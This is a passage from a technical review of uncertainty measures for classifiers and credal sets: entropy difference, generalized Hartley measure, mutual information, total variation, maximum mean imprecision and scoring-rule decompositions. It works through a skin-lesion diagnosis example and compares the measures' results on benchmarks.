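*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* measures epistemic uncertainty by the entropy difference, mainly to allow comparison with other credal classifiers, which already use it. Another reason is that the generalized Hartley measure (GH) involves 2^K subsets of the K classes, which makes it hard to compute, especially with 100 classes. For a medical task with two classes, where computation is not a problem, the paper instead uses the width of the probability interval, citing better theoretical properties and test results.

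The main weakness of the entropy difference, its dependence on where the credal set lies, therefore remains when there are many classes. Suppose a clinic distinguishes 1,000 skin conditions and has lost a tenth of its records for each of two types of lesion. The surviving records for the first type all show the same condition, while those for the second are spread evenly over all 1,000. GH is 0.997 bits for both types, but the entropy difference is 1.47 bits for the first and 0.54 bits for the second.

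### Dividing by log2 K

With K classes, entropy and the generalized Hartley measure (GH) can both reach log2 K, which is 1 bit for two classes and 9.97 bits for 1,000. A score of 1 bit is therefore the maximum with two classes but fairly low with 1,000. Researchers usually divide by log2 K so that every score lies between 0 and 1. Within a single task, this doesn't change how the scores rank, so anything that depends only on ranking, such as the accuracy-rejection curve, stays the same. The division matters only for thresholds and for comparisons between tasks.

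The table shows the effect of the division in two cases. In the GH columns, a tenth of the records are missing. The entropy columns are for a single prediction in which one class has a probability of 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Classes | GH | GH / log2 K | Entropy | Entropy / log2 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.332 | 0.100 | 0.786 | 0.237 |
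| 100 | 0.664 | 0.100 | 1.132 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.100 | 1.465 | 0.147 |

Dividing GH by log2 K recovers the missing share ε exactly. This share stays at 0.1, but GH grows tenfold because settling the diagnosis of a lost record takes more questions when there are more possible diagnoses. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues also consider the value ε intuitive for such a mixture.

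For entropy, the division overcorrects. The best guess is wrong 10% of the time in every row, yet the normalised score falls from 0.469 to 0.147. With two classes, a normalised entropy of 0.147 would mean an error rate of about 2%. So a threshold chosen on one task still doesn't carry over to another.

Normalised scores also depend on how many labels the designer lists. If a lesion is equally likely to be a mole or a melanoma, its entropy is 1 bit. Adding 998 conditions that the clinic has already ruled out leaves the entropy at 1 bit, as one of Shannon's axioms requires. The normalised score, however, drops from 1 to 0.10, which makes the diagnosis look more certain although the clinic has learned nothing new.

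Normalised GH can also be low when much remains to be learned. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with two imaginary cases, the mass on the whole set of diagnoses after 100 biopsies is 2/102, so normalised GH is 0.02 whether there are two possible diagnoses or 1,000. But if there are 1,000 equally common diagnoses, at least 900 have not yet appeared. A diagnosis that has appeared once receives the interval [0.0098, 0.0294], which excludes its true probability of 0.001. This error comes from the model that produced the credal set, and it cannot be detected from normalised GH.

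Mutual information grows much faster with the number of classes in this situation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, for well-behaved models trained on a large number n of examples, it is approximately

I ≈ (1/2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k,

summed over all K classes. Here p_k is the true probability of class k, and σ_k²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

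If the clinic estimates each probability by the share of past cases with that diagnosis, σ_k² is p_k(1 − p_k), so each term of the sum is 1 − p_k and the terms add up to K − 1. Mutual information is then about 0.72(K − 1)/n bits. After 10,000 biopsies, this is 0.0006 bits for ten diagnoses and 0.072 bits for 1,000, which is 111 times as much. Dividing by log2 K reduces the ratio to 37. The remaining difference is real, because the clinic has to estimate many more frequencies from the same number of cases.

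### The weight of unlikely classes

With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while an even split between two classes has 1 bit. A clinic that rejects the photographs with the highest entropy would therefore reject the first prediction before the second, although the first prediction's best guess is wrong 10% of the time and the second's 50%. As before, this order suits a clinic that wants to narrow down the diagnosis, but not one that wants to avoid wrong labels.

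The 999 unlikely classes contribute 1.33 of the 1.47 bits of entropy. Each has a probability of about 0.0001 and a surprise of 13.3 bits, so it adds only 0.0013 bits. The reversal starts at 41 classes. With more classes, entropy also becomes a less precise guide to the chance of error. If the best guess has a probability of 0.9, entropy can range from 0.469 to 0.569 bits for three classes, but from 0.469 to 1.465 bits for 1,000.

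The complaint about unlikely classes goes back at least to 2009, when Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos objected in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification* that the probabilities of unimportant classes heavily influence entropy. Their alternative, best-versus-second-best sampling, requests labels for the images with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. The gap is about 0.9 for the confident prediction and 0 for the even split, so the even split would be labelled first.

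Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) also limited the influence of unlikely classes in *GEN*, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They replaced Shannon entropy with the sum of p^γ(1 − p)^γ over only the most probable classes, for example the top 100 of ImageNet's 1,000. Without this cut-off, the terms from hundreds of unlikely classes could make up most of the sum.

However, GEN does not correct the ranking that Joshi and colleagues objected to. With γ = 0.1, a typical setting, a probability of 0.0001 still contributes about 0.4 to the sum. Even after the cut-off, the confident prediction scores about 40 and the even split less than 2. This ranking makes sense for the task, because a little probability spread over many classes may be a sign that the input belongs to none of them, even when the top class has a high probability.

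Recent tests support both concerns, but not consistently. In the accuracy-rejection experiments of *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, entropy was clearly worse than one minus the highest probability on ImageNetV2 and Caltech-101, but hardly worse on Tiny ImageNet and no worse on CIFAR-100. Caltech-101 and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number of classes, so the number of classes alone does not explain the difference. How each network spreads the remaining probability over the classes below the top one probably matters more.

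Ignoring the unlikely classes does not reliably solve the problem either. Chau and colleagues also ranked photographs by the second-highest probability alone. This was better than entropy by 2.6 percentage points on Caltech-101 and 1.0 on ImageNetV2, but worse by 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny ImageNet.

GH for nested prediction sets gives less weight to labels further down the ranking, but the weight never reaches zero. The p-value of the label in position j is multiplied by log2(j/(j − 1)), which is 1 for the second label, 0.58 for the third, 0.15 for the tenth and 0.0014 for the thousandth. A long list of weak candidates therefore still raises GH. If the labels in positions 101 to 1,000 all have a p-value of 0.05, they add 0.17 bits in total, whereas an unweighted sum of the p-values would increase by 45.

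For unfamiliar inputs, the weak candidate labels can be the most informative. Chau and colleagues used a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to detect pictures of clothing. Adding up the p-values of all labels except the top one scored 96.7%, compared with 95.7% for GH and 92.8% for the second-highest p-value alone. But on images from CIFAR-100, the three scores were within a point of each other and GH was highest. These tests had only ten known classes, so they don't show how much of the benefit remains with 1,000.

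Unlikely classes can inflate mutual information too. The approximation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* divides each variance by the probability of the class, so the same amount of disagreement counts for more when the class is unlikely. Suppose five networks all give a mole a probability of 0.9, but each gives the remaining 0.1 to a different rare condition. They agree on the diagnosis and its probability, yet their mutual information is 0.232 bits, nearly twice the value for networks A, B and C, which disagree about the diagnosis.

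### The ceiling set by the number of networks

However many classes there are, the mutual information of M networks cannot exceed log2 M bits, because a label cannot reveal more about which network is right than the log2 M bits needed to identify it. For five networks, the limit is 2.32 bits, which they reach only if no two of them give any probability to the same class. Christensen and colleagues combine this limit with the one set by the number of classes, K, so that mutual information is at most the logarithm of K or of M, whichever is smaller. The number of classes is usually the tighter limit when there are two or three classes, but the number of networks almost always is when there are 1,000.

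Conditional entropy has no such ceiling and can reach log2 K, or 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes. More than half of a five-network ensemble's uncertainty must therefore count as aleatoric whenever the total exceeds 4.64 bits. The table shows the smallest possible aleatoric share when the average prediction is uniform, which maximizes the total.

| Networks | Ceiling on mutual information (bits) | Smallest aleatoric share, 10 classes | Smallest aleatoric share, 1,000 classes |
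|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 30% | 77% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0% | 67% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0% | 0% |

The aleatoric share is as low as 77% only if each of the five networks spreads its probability evenly over its own 200 classes, with no overlap. Real networks overlap much more, so their aleatoric share is higher. A clinic that reads the split literally would conclude that more data could remove at most a quarter of its uncertainty, even if the networks had learned nothing.

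This limit applies when total uncertainty is high. Christensen and colleagues describe a restricted region for small ensembles when predictions are very confident, so a small ensemble can understate the epistemic share when total uncertainty is either high or low. They tested ensembles only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have at most ten classes, so their experiments don't show how much the log2 M ceiling distorts results with hundreds of classes.

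They also applied a jackknife correction, which estimates the bias of a small sample by leaving out one member at a time. The correction can raise an estimate above the ceiling, but not by much. If five networks are each certain of a different class, mutual information is 2.32 bits for all five and 2 bits for any four. The corrected value is 5 × 2.32 − 4 × 2 = 3.61 bits, still far below 9.97.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that the ceiling makes mutual information unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than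 that of the CIFAR-10 images. Among images with the same aleatoric uncertainty, average epistemic uncertainty fell as the share of house numbers in the test set grew.

The experiment shows that mutual information can fail at this task, but it is weaker evidence that the ceiling caused the failure. Five networks reach the ceiling of 2.32 bits only when no two of them give any probability to the same class, and networks trained on the same data rarely disagree that much. A more likely cause is that the networks gave similar predictions for the house numbers. The ceiling matters more when interpreting the size of the epistemic share than when only ranking inputs by mutual information.

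The entropy difference can exceed log2 M without being a better measure of disagreement. Suppose one network gives all its probability to one class and another spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000. Mutual information is 0.99 bits, just below its ceiling of 1 bit for two networks, and GH is also almost exactly 1 bit. The entropy difference is 9.97 bits, the same as for complete ignorance. This correctly reflects that the randomness could be anything from none to the maximum, but both networks give some probability to the same class, and no distribution in the credal set makes any other class more likely than that one.

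## Measures proposed instead

Most of the proposed replacements drop the logarithm and measure uncertainty as the chance of being wrong or as a distance between distributions. This removes the steep ends of the entropy curve and usually takes less computation than the generalised Hartley measure (GH). However, the replacements lose some of the properties that made the two baselines attractive, such as additivity.

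### A two-class measure based on the best guess

Hüllermeier and colleagues wanted to measure uncertainty about which label to predict. They started from an earlier score for active learning, which measures how clearly one label beats the other. If the probability of melanoma lies in [a, b] and the alternative is a mole, the odds in favour of melanoma are at least a/(1 − a), and the odds in favour of a mole are at least (1 − b)/b. Let u be the larger of the two. It has no upper limit and falls as uncertainty rises, so they convert it to 1/(1 + u), which equals min(1 − a, b). This is their total, and it splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

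min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

| Interval | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| [0, 0.2] | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns of numbers are error rates. The total is the highest error rate that the interval allows if the clinic guesses the label whose lower probability is higher. The aleatoric part is the lowest error rate the clinic could have if it knew the true probability. The epistemic part is the width of the interval, which is also GH for two classes, so unlike the entropy difference, it doesn't depend on where the interval lies. The total is still higher for [0.4, 0.6], which leaves the diagnosis open, than for [0, 0.2].

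Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that only this total satisfies six axioms:

- A label known with certainty scores 0.
- Complete ignorance scores 1.
- Swapping the two labels changes nothing.
- Extending an interval by δ at both ends has the same effect wherever the interval lies.
- Moving a known probability towards 1/2 has an effect that depends only on how much closer it gets.
- Moving by δ and extending by δ at both ends count equally.

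These axioms also explain why, under this measure, aleatoric uncertainty cannot exceed 1/2 while epistemic uncertainty can reach 1. Starting from a certain label, we reach complete ignorance by moving the probability to 1/2 and then extending the interval by 1/2 at both ends. The two steps count equally and add up to 1, so a coin known to be fair scores 1/2. The last axiom is the easiest to dispute. If extending counted only a third as much as moving, the fair coin would score 0.75.

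Hüllermeier and colleagues call the two scales "a bit peculiar" and defend them by pointing out that ignorance of the probabilities always leaves randomness possible, whereas randomness can exist without ignorance. A simpler reason is that, with two labels and known probabilities, the best guess is wrong at most half the time, but a guess made in complete ignorance could be wrong every time.

That reason assumes the clinic commits to one label. A clinic that tosses a coin is wrong half the time whatever the true probability is, so its guaranteed error rate is 1/2 for [0.5, 0.5], [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 1]. If the clinic may randomise, the guaranteed error rate is therefore at its maximum for every interval that contains 0.5, as upper entropy is.

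### Total variation for more than two classes

The formula above works only for two classes. González-García and colleagues extend it to more classes with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. For networks A and C, the distance is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4.

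They measure total uncertainty as the distance from certainty. A distribution p is at a distance of 1 − p(y) from the distribution that is certain of label y. For each label, they take the member of the credal set that is furthest from certainty, and then choose the label for which this distance is smallest. The result is

total = 1 − the largest lower probability of any class.

For the triangle, the lower probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the total is 0.7.

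The aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution is 1 − max p(y), the error rate when predicting its most likely label. A credal set has a range of such values. For the triangle, the range runs from 0.3, at network A, to 0.66, at a mixture with weights of 0.2 on B and 0.8 on C, which gives the probabilities (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). The lowest value always occurs at one of the networks. Finding the highest may require a solver if the networks differ in their most likely label.

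Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two members of the set. For an ensemble, it is enough to compare the networks in pairs. If networks A and B are 0.2 apart, B and C are 0.3 apart, and A and C are 0.4 apart, the epistemic uncertainty is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

With two classes, the interval [0.4, 0.6] has a total of 0.6, aleatoric values from 0.4 to 0.5 and an epistemic value of 0.1. The total and the lowest aleatoric value match the earlier measure, but the epistemic value is half as large:

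total = lowest aleatoric value + 2 × epistemic value.

González-García and colleagues halve the distance so that epistemic uncertainty can't exceed the total under any of the distances their framework allows. Two members that are each within a distance T of the same point can be up to 2T apart. With total variation, epistemic uncertainty wouldn't exceed the total even without the halving. If the total is T, some label has a probability of at least 1 − T under every member, so the probability of any event that includes this label varies by at most T across members. The same holds for events that exclude the label, because their complements include it. Dropping the halving would also remove the factor of two from the two-class equation.

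The equation can fail when there are three classes. Suppose two networks both give a mole a probability of 0.6, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to melanoma and the other gives it to keratosis. The total is 0.4, the lowest aleatoric value is 0.4, and the distance between the networks is 0.4, so the total is less than the sum of the other two. This is not a problem for González-García and colleagues, because they define each part separately and never calculate one by subtraction.

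Total variation addresses two criticisms of the baselines, because its epistemic part stays the same when a credal set moves without changing shape, and it needs little computation. With ten networks and 1,000 classes, the epistemic part needs 45,000 differences, one per class for each of the 45 pairs of networks, whereas the generalized Hartley measure (GH) needs a sum over 2^1,000 sets.

Unlike the Hartley measure, this proposal does not reflect the number of possibilities. Under complete ignorance, total uncertainty is 1 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.5, whether there are two possible skin conditions or 1,000. If a clinic narrowed 1,000 possible diagnoses down to two, neither value would change, although GH would fall from 9.97 bits to 1. The epistemic value also depends only on the two ensemble members furthest apart. Removing network B leaves it at 0.2, while GH falls from 0.458 to 0.4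 bits.

The same framework allows other distances. For ordered labels, González-García and colleagues suggest the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A network that predicts "mild" is then closer to one that predicts "moderate" than to one that predicts "fatal".

### One badly calibrated network

Measures that rely on the extreme members of a credal set are vulnerable to a single bad member. González-García and colleagues tested this by adding a model that is certain of the same class for every input. Suppose the clinic's ensemble gains a network D that assigns probability 1 to keratosis for every photograph. The table compares the lesion in the running example with a clear mole, for which A, B and C all give the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

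| Measure | Clear mole, without D | Ambiguous lesion, without D | Clear mole, with D | Ambiguous lesion, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (total variation) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Largest distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Upper entropy | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| GH | 0 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

With D in the ensemble, the lower probabilities of mole and melanoma are 0 for every photograph. The total is then 1 minus the lowest probability that any network gives to keratosis. It rises as the other networks get better at ruling out keratosis. The clear mole therefore looks more uncertain than the ambiguous lesion, and the clinic would send the easy photographs to the dermatologist first. In the test, the accuracy-rejection curves were inverted in the same way.

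Upper entropy still ranks the two photographs correctly, and GH does so by a narrow margin. González-García and colleagues blame the credal set rather than the measures. No measure can fully repair a set that includes an absurd prediction, but theirs make the error worse. An ensemble of any size has the same problem, because nine good networks cannot offset one bad one when the measures depend only on the extremes. Checking each network's accuracy before building the credal set would remove a model as bad as D, though not one that fails only on certain kinds of photograph.

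### Maximum mean imprecision

In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues compare a credal set's upper and lower probabilities directly. The general form of their measure, maximum mean imprecision, is the largest gap between the upper and lower average of any function in a chosen family. If the functions simply indicate whether an event occurs, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

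MMI = max over events A of [upper probability of A − lower probability of A].

For the triangle, the event with the largest gap is "mole", with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, so MMI is 0.4. The gap also equals 1 minus the lower probabilities of both the event and its opposite, here 1 − 0.3 − 0.3. It is the probability that can't be assigned to the event or its opposite based on the evidence. For the interval [0.4, 0.6], MMI is the width, 0.2. If a clinic has lost a share ε of its records, MMI is exactly ε, however many diagnoses are possible.

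The formula seems to require a check of all 2^K events. Chau and colleagues therefore offer an upper bound that needs only one pass over the classes:

MMI ≤ 1 − the sum of the lower probabilities of the single classes.

The right-hand side is the share ε from the earlier upper limit on an ensemble's GH, and the derivation is the same. The bound is exact for the triangle, at 0.4, but it can be too high. For the earlier ensemble in which each of three networks rules out a different diagnosis, the bound is 1, although no event has a gap above 0.5. For an ensemble of M networks, the bound is at most M − 1 times the true value, because the probability left over is at most the sum of the distances from one network to each of the others.

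González-García and colleagues later showed that the bound isn't needed for an ensemble. The event with the largest gap has its highest probability under one network and its lowest under another, so MMI is the largest total variation distance between any two networks. Their epistemic measure is therefore half of MMI. This weakens their objection that MMI can't distinguish credal sets with the same lower and upper probabilities, since their measure can't either. Their measure gives the same value to the triangle and to the larger set built from the class ranges.

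MMI is zero only when the credal set contains a single distribution. Unlike GH and the entropy difference, it also never rises when classes are merged, because every event in the merged problem was already an event in the original one. Bronevich and Rozenberg ranked this combination of properties above subadditivity, but none of their three extensions of the Hartley measure has both.

However, it is not additive. Two photographs about which the clinic knows nothing each score 1, and the pair also scores 1 instead of 2. The event-based version is not subadditive either. For the two photographs whose diagnoses might always match or always differ, the probability of a match ranges from 0 to 1, so the pair scores 1 although each photograph alone scores 0. Chau and colleagues prove additivity and subadditivity under extra conditions, including a family of functions that add a value for the first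 photograph to a value for the second. The event "the diagnoses match" cannot be written as such a sum. Their experiments use the event-based version, so the theorem doesn't support their remark that the measure they tested satisfies all six axioms. As with GH, these failures matter little for a classifier that labels one photograph at a time.

### Why volume fails beyond two classes

A more obvious measure of ignorance is the geometric size of the credal set. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) found in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* that it works for two classes, where the volume is the length of the interval. With three classes, the volume is an area. The triangle formed by networks A, B and C covers 6% of the area of all possible distributions.

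The objection from the section on GH applies here, because without network B the triangle is a line with no area, although A and C still disagree. The problem gets worse with more classes, because a set needs at least K corners to have any volume in the space of distributions over K classes. With ten networks and 100 classes, the volume is zero whatever the networks predict.

Sale and colleagues considered measuring each set in its own dimension, so that a line has a length and a triangle an area. This measure is not continuous, because it jumps when a triangle flattens into a line. It can also give a set a lower value than one of its parts. For example, a triangle with a base of 0.4 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.02, but its base has a length of 0.4. They also tried replacing a flat set with a full-dimensional one of similar volume, but this breaks continuity too.

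Even when a credal set has positive volume, most of that volume lies close to the boundary if there are many classes. Shrinking every length in the set by 5% leaves 90% of the volume with three classes, but only 0.6% with 100. Sale and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and point out that the choice of boundary is often arbitrary. Two designers who choose nearly the same credal set could therefore report very different amounts of ignorance.

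### Replacing the logarithm with another loss

The measures above apply to credal sets. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proposes measures for ensembles and other second-order distributions. It keeps the structure of the entropy split but changes the penalty for a bad prediction. Total uncertainty is the loss the clinic expects if it predicts with the networks' average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect if it learned which network was right before predicting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much the clinic expects to reduce its loss by learning which network was right.

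With the log loss, total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information, respectively. The squared loss, or Brier loss, sums the squared errors of the stated probabilities. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The table gives each split as total = aleatoric + epistemic, for the three lesion networks and for two pairs of two-class networks.

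| Loss | Total | Networks A, B and C | Probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 | Probabilities 0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | S(p̄) | 1.486 = 1.363 + 0.123 | 1 = 0.971 + 0.029 | 0.469 = 0.361 + 0.108 |
| Squared | 1 − Σ p̄(y)² | 0.620 = 0.567 + 0.053 | 0.500 = 0.480 + 0.020 | 0.180 = 0.160 + 0.020 |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p̄(y) | 0.500 = 0.467 + 0.033 | 0.500 = 0.400 + 0.100 | 0.100 = 0.100 + 0 |

The last two columns show how much the choice of loss matters. The two predictions in each pair differ by 0.2. Mutual information is higher for the pair near the end of the scale, the squared-loss measure is the same for both pairs, and the zero-one measure is nonzero only for the pair whose predictions lead to different diagnoses. The dependence on location that critics found in entropy therefore comes from the log loss, and changing the loss can remove or even reverse it.

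Under the zero-one loss, epistemic uncertainty is the average of

max p_m(y) − p_m(ŷ),

where ŷ is the most likely label under the average prediction. In the lesion example, ŷ is mole. Networks A and B also favour the mole and contribute nothing, while C gives keratosis 0.4 and the mole 0.3, so the average is 0.1/3.

This measure ignores any disagreement that doesn't affect the top label. If two networks give a mole probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, the measure is zero, although mutual information is 0.24 bits, about twice its value for A, B and C. This happens because the zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 has the same expected loss when stating 0.99, because the predicted label is the same. As Hofman and colleagues acknowledge, a value of zero therefore means only that the networks agree on which label to predict, and the clinic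 may still not know the probabilities.

Changing the loss does not resolve the objection about ignorance either. For a uniform belief about the probability of melanoma, the zero-one loss gives a total uncertainty of 0.5, half of it epistemic. That share is higher than under the log loss or the squared loss, but still far below the nearly 100% that Wimmer and colleagues expected.

### Uncertainty about each label

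A single uncertainty value for a photograph doesn't show which diagnosis is uncertain. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale et al.) treats each class as a yes-or-no question and measures its uncertainty separately. Each network gives the class a probability p. With the squared loss, the total uncertainty for the class is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of p.

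| Label | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.027 |
| Melanoma | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.007 |
| Keratosis | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Sum | 0.620 | 0.567 | 0.053 |

The networks disagree least about melanoma, which is useful to know if the clinic most fears missing melanoma. The sums equal the squared-loss figures from the previous table, so the label-wise view adds detail without changing the overall result. This no longer holds with the log loss. The entropies of the three questions add up to 2.60 bits, more than the maximum of 1.58 bits for three classes, because the questions overlap. If the answer to one is yes, the other two answers must be no.

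Sale and colleagues prove that the variance-based measures satisfy all but one of their axioms. The measures satisfy the axiom about location, which mutual information violates, but not the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be greatest for a uniform second-order distribution. That requirement conflicts with another axiom, as shown earlier.

Sale and colleagues' medical example is a scan of a patient with several tumours. The ensemble had low aleatoric and almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma, but high uncertainty of both kinds about lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest saving time by asking experts to label more scans only for lung cancer and lymphoma. This assumes that the networks' agreement about melanoma is justified, which one scan cannot show.

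### Matching the measure to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no single measure is best and that each task needs its own.

The argument is strongest for abstention, where there is a proof. Suppose the clinic rejects photographs one by one and plots the average loss on the rest against the rejection rate. The expected area under this curve is smallest if the clinic always rejects the remaining photograph with the highest expected loss. If it kept a photograph with a higher expected loss longer than one with a lower expected loss, swapping them would lower the expected curve at some rejection rates and raise it at none. The clinic's own estimate of the expected loss is total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss that it uses to count errors.

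Of the earlier predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), entropy and the squared loss both rank the second as more uncertain, so it is rejected first, while the zero-one loss gives the opposite order. The squared-loss totals are 0.50 for the first prediction and 0.56 for the second. With two classes, all three losses give the same order, so the choice of loss matters only when a prediction spreads its probability over more than two labels.

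The proof relies on ranking photographs by their true expected loss, but the clinic has only its networks' estimates of that loss. If those estimates are poor, a mismatched measure could still do better. Hofman and colleagues also point out that researchers often use rejection curves to judge aleatoric and epistemic measures, although the proof implies that total uncertainty is the right criterion for rejection. A poor curve for an epistemic measure may therefore be due more to the choice of test than to a fault in the measure.

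For other tasks, Hofman and colleagues rely on experiments, in which mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs and the zero-one epistemic measure was best for active learning. They think the zero-one measure did better in active learning because the information in a label is useful mainly where the networks disagree about the most likely class. A label is also informative when two networks give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 that a lesion is a mole, since a label of melanoma would count heavily against the second network. But both networks already predict a mole, so learning which is right would not change the diagnosis. The experiments scored classifiers by how often they predicted the wrong class, so a clinic that needed accurate probabilities might find the zero-one measure a poor guide to which lesions to biopsy.

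## How the measures perform in tests

Most tests of measures on credal sets use accuracy-rejection curves, even for epistemic measures. In these tests, the generalised Hartley measure (GH) usually beats the entropy difference, S^* − S_*, and newer measures match GH with less computation. But abstention depends on errors of every kind, so it is unclear whether these tests measure ignorance at all.

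### Nine two-class data sets

Hüllermeier and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on nine standard two-class data sets. For each, they trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on 70% of the cases and plotted accuracy-rejection curves for the other 30%, averaging over 100 random splits. Each tree estimated the probability of the positive class from the cases in one of its leaves, and reweighting the trees gave an interval [a, b] for each test case.

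Only two measures, the entropy difference as an epistemic measure and S^* − GH as an aleatoric one, performed clearly worse than the others, and both are residuals. Hüllermeier and colleagues conclude that measures with better theoretical support also work better in practice. They also report that their own split, min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a), was the only one in which all three parts gave good curves.

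The test has fewer separate results than curves. With two classes, lower entropy is the entropy of the end of the interval further from 1/2, so it ranks cases in the same order as min(a, 1 − b), and the two curves must coincide. The two totals, S^* and min(1 − a, b), also rank all intervals that exclude 1/2 in the same order, and both place them below the intervals that include it. Their curves can differ only while the learner is still rejecting cases whose interval includes 1/2.

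The two measures failed because they rank cases poorly. Subtraction alone does not explain this, since min(a, 1 − b) is also a total minus GH and did well. The entropy difference is much higher for [0, 0.2] than for [0.4, 0.6], so a clinic using it would reject a lesion on which its best guess is wrong at most 20% of the time before one on which it is wrong at least 40% of the time. The remainder S^* − GH is too low for wide intervals. It is 0.4 bits for [0.2, 0.8] but 0.469 for a known probability of 0.1, so the clinic would reject the second lesion and keep the first, whose diagnosis is less certain.

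### From seven to 100 classes

In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues extended the test to tasks with seven, ten and 100 classes. They trained ten random forests with randomly chosen settings on a data set of obesity levels and another of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used ten ready-made neural networks and divided the test images into ten portions. The spread of the CIFAR results therefore reflects differences between test images, not between training runs.

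Maximum mean imprecision (MMI), the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, gave almost the same curves as GH, and both performed better than the entropy difference. An upper bound on MMI that is quick to compute did about as well. On CIFAR-100, where Chau and colleagues considered exact GH and MMI infeasible to compute, the bound still performed better than the entropy difference.

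They attribute the similarity of MMI and GH to six shared axioms, but neither measure satisfies all six in general, and the formulas offer a simpler explanation. With two classes, both measures equal the width of the interval. With three, GH can be rewritten as

GH = 0.415 × (1 − sum of lower probabilities) + 0.585 × (sum of upper probabilities − 1),

where both sums run over the single classes. The first bracket is the quick bound on MMI. For networks A, B and C, the brackets are 0.4 and 0.5, which again gives 0.458 bits.

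Chau and colleagues also compared the values directly, using ten forests and one split of a small three-class wine data set. GH, MMI and the bound were highly but not perfectly correlated, while MMI and the entropy difference were not closely related. Part of the correlation between GH and the bound follows from the formula.

The same caution applies to a 2025 review by Hoarau and colleagues. Chau and colleagues report that the review found a perfect correlation between GH and the two-class form of MMI, and suggest that the equivalence may hold for any number of classes. But with two classes the measures have the same formula, so any data would have produced a perfect correlation. With many classes, they can differ widely. Suppose there are 1,000 possible skin conditions. If a clinic has narrowed the diagnosis to two and knows nothing more, GH is 1 bit and MMI is 1. If a clinic knows how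 often each condition occurs but has lost a tenth of its records, GH is almost the same, at 0.997 bits, but MMI is only 0.1.

### Sixty-four data sets

In the broadest comparison, González-García and colleagues used 64 tabular data sets from the KEEL repository, each with between 80 and about 101,000 cases. For each of ten random splits of a data set, they trained ten random forests on 70% of the cases and tested them on the rest. The forests voted on the label, and their average probabilities broke ties.

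The table gives the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve, as a percentage, with its standard deviation. It also gives the share of steps along the curve at which accuracy did not fall, and the time to score a whole test set on an eight-core desktop processor. The last two figures are for the 59 data sets with at most ten classes.

| Part | Measure | Area, up to 10 classes | Steps without a fall | Seconds | Area, more than 10 classes |
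|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | GH | 87.1 ± 11.5 | 65.9% | 8.7 | not reported |
| Epistemic | S^* − S_* | 79.5 ± 17.0 | 46.7% | 9.3 | 84.5 ± 11.3 |
| Epistemic | Total variation | 86.8 ± 12.0 | 64.6% | 0.004 | 89.8 ± 7.1 |
| Aleatoric | S^* − GH | 83.8 ± 11.5 | 52.4% | 18.1 | not reported |
| Aleatoric | S_* | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6% | 0.001 | 92.9 ± 4.2 |
| Aleatoric | Total variation | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6% | 0.3 | 92.9 ± 4.1 |
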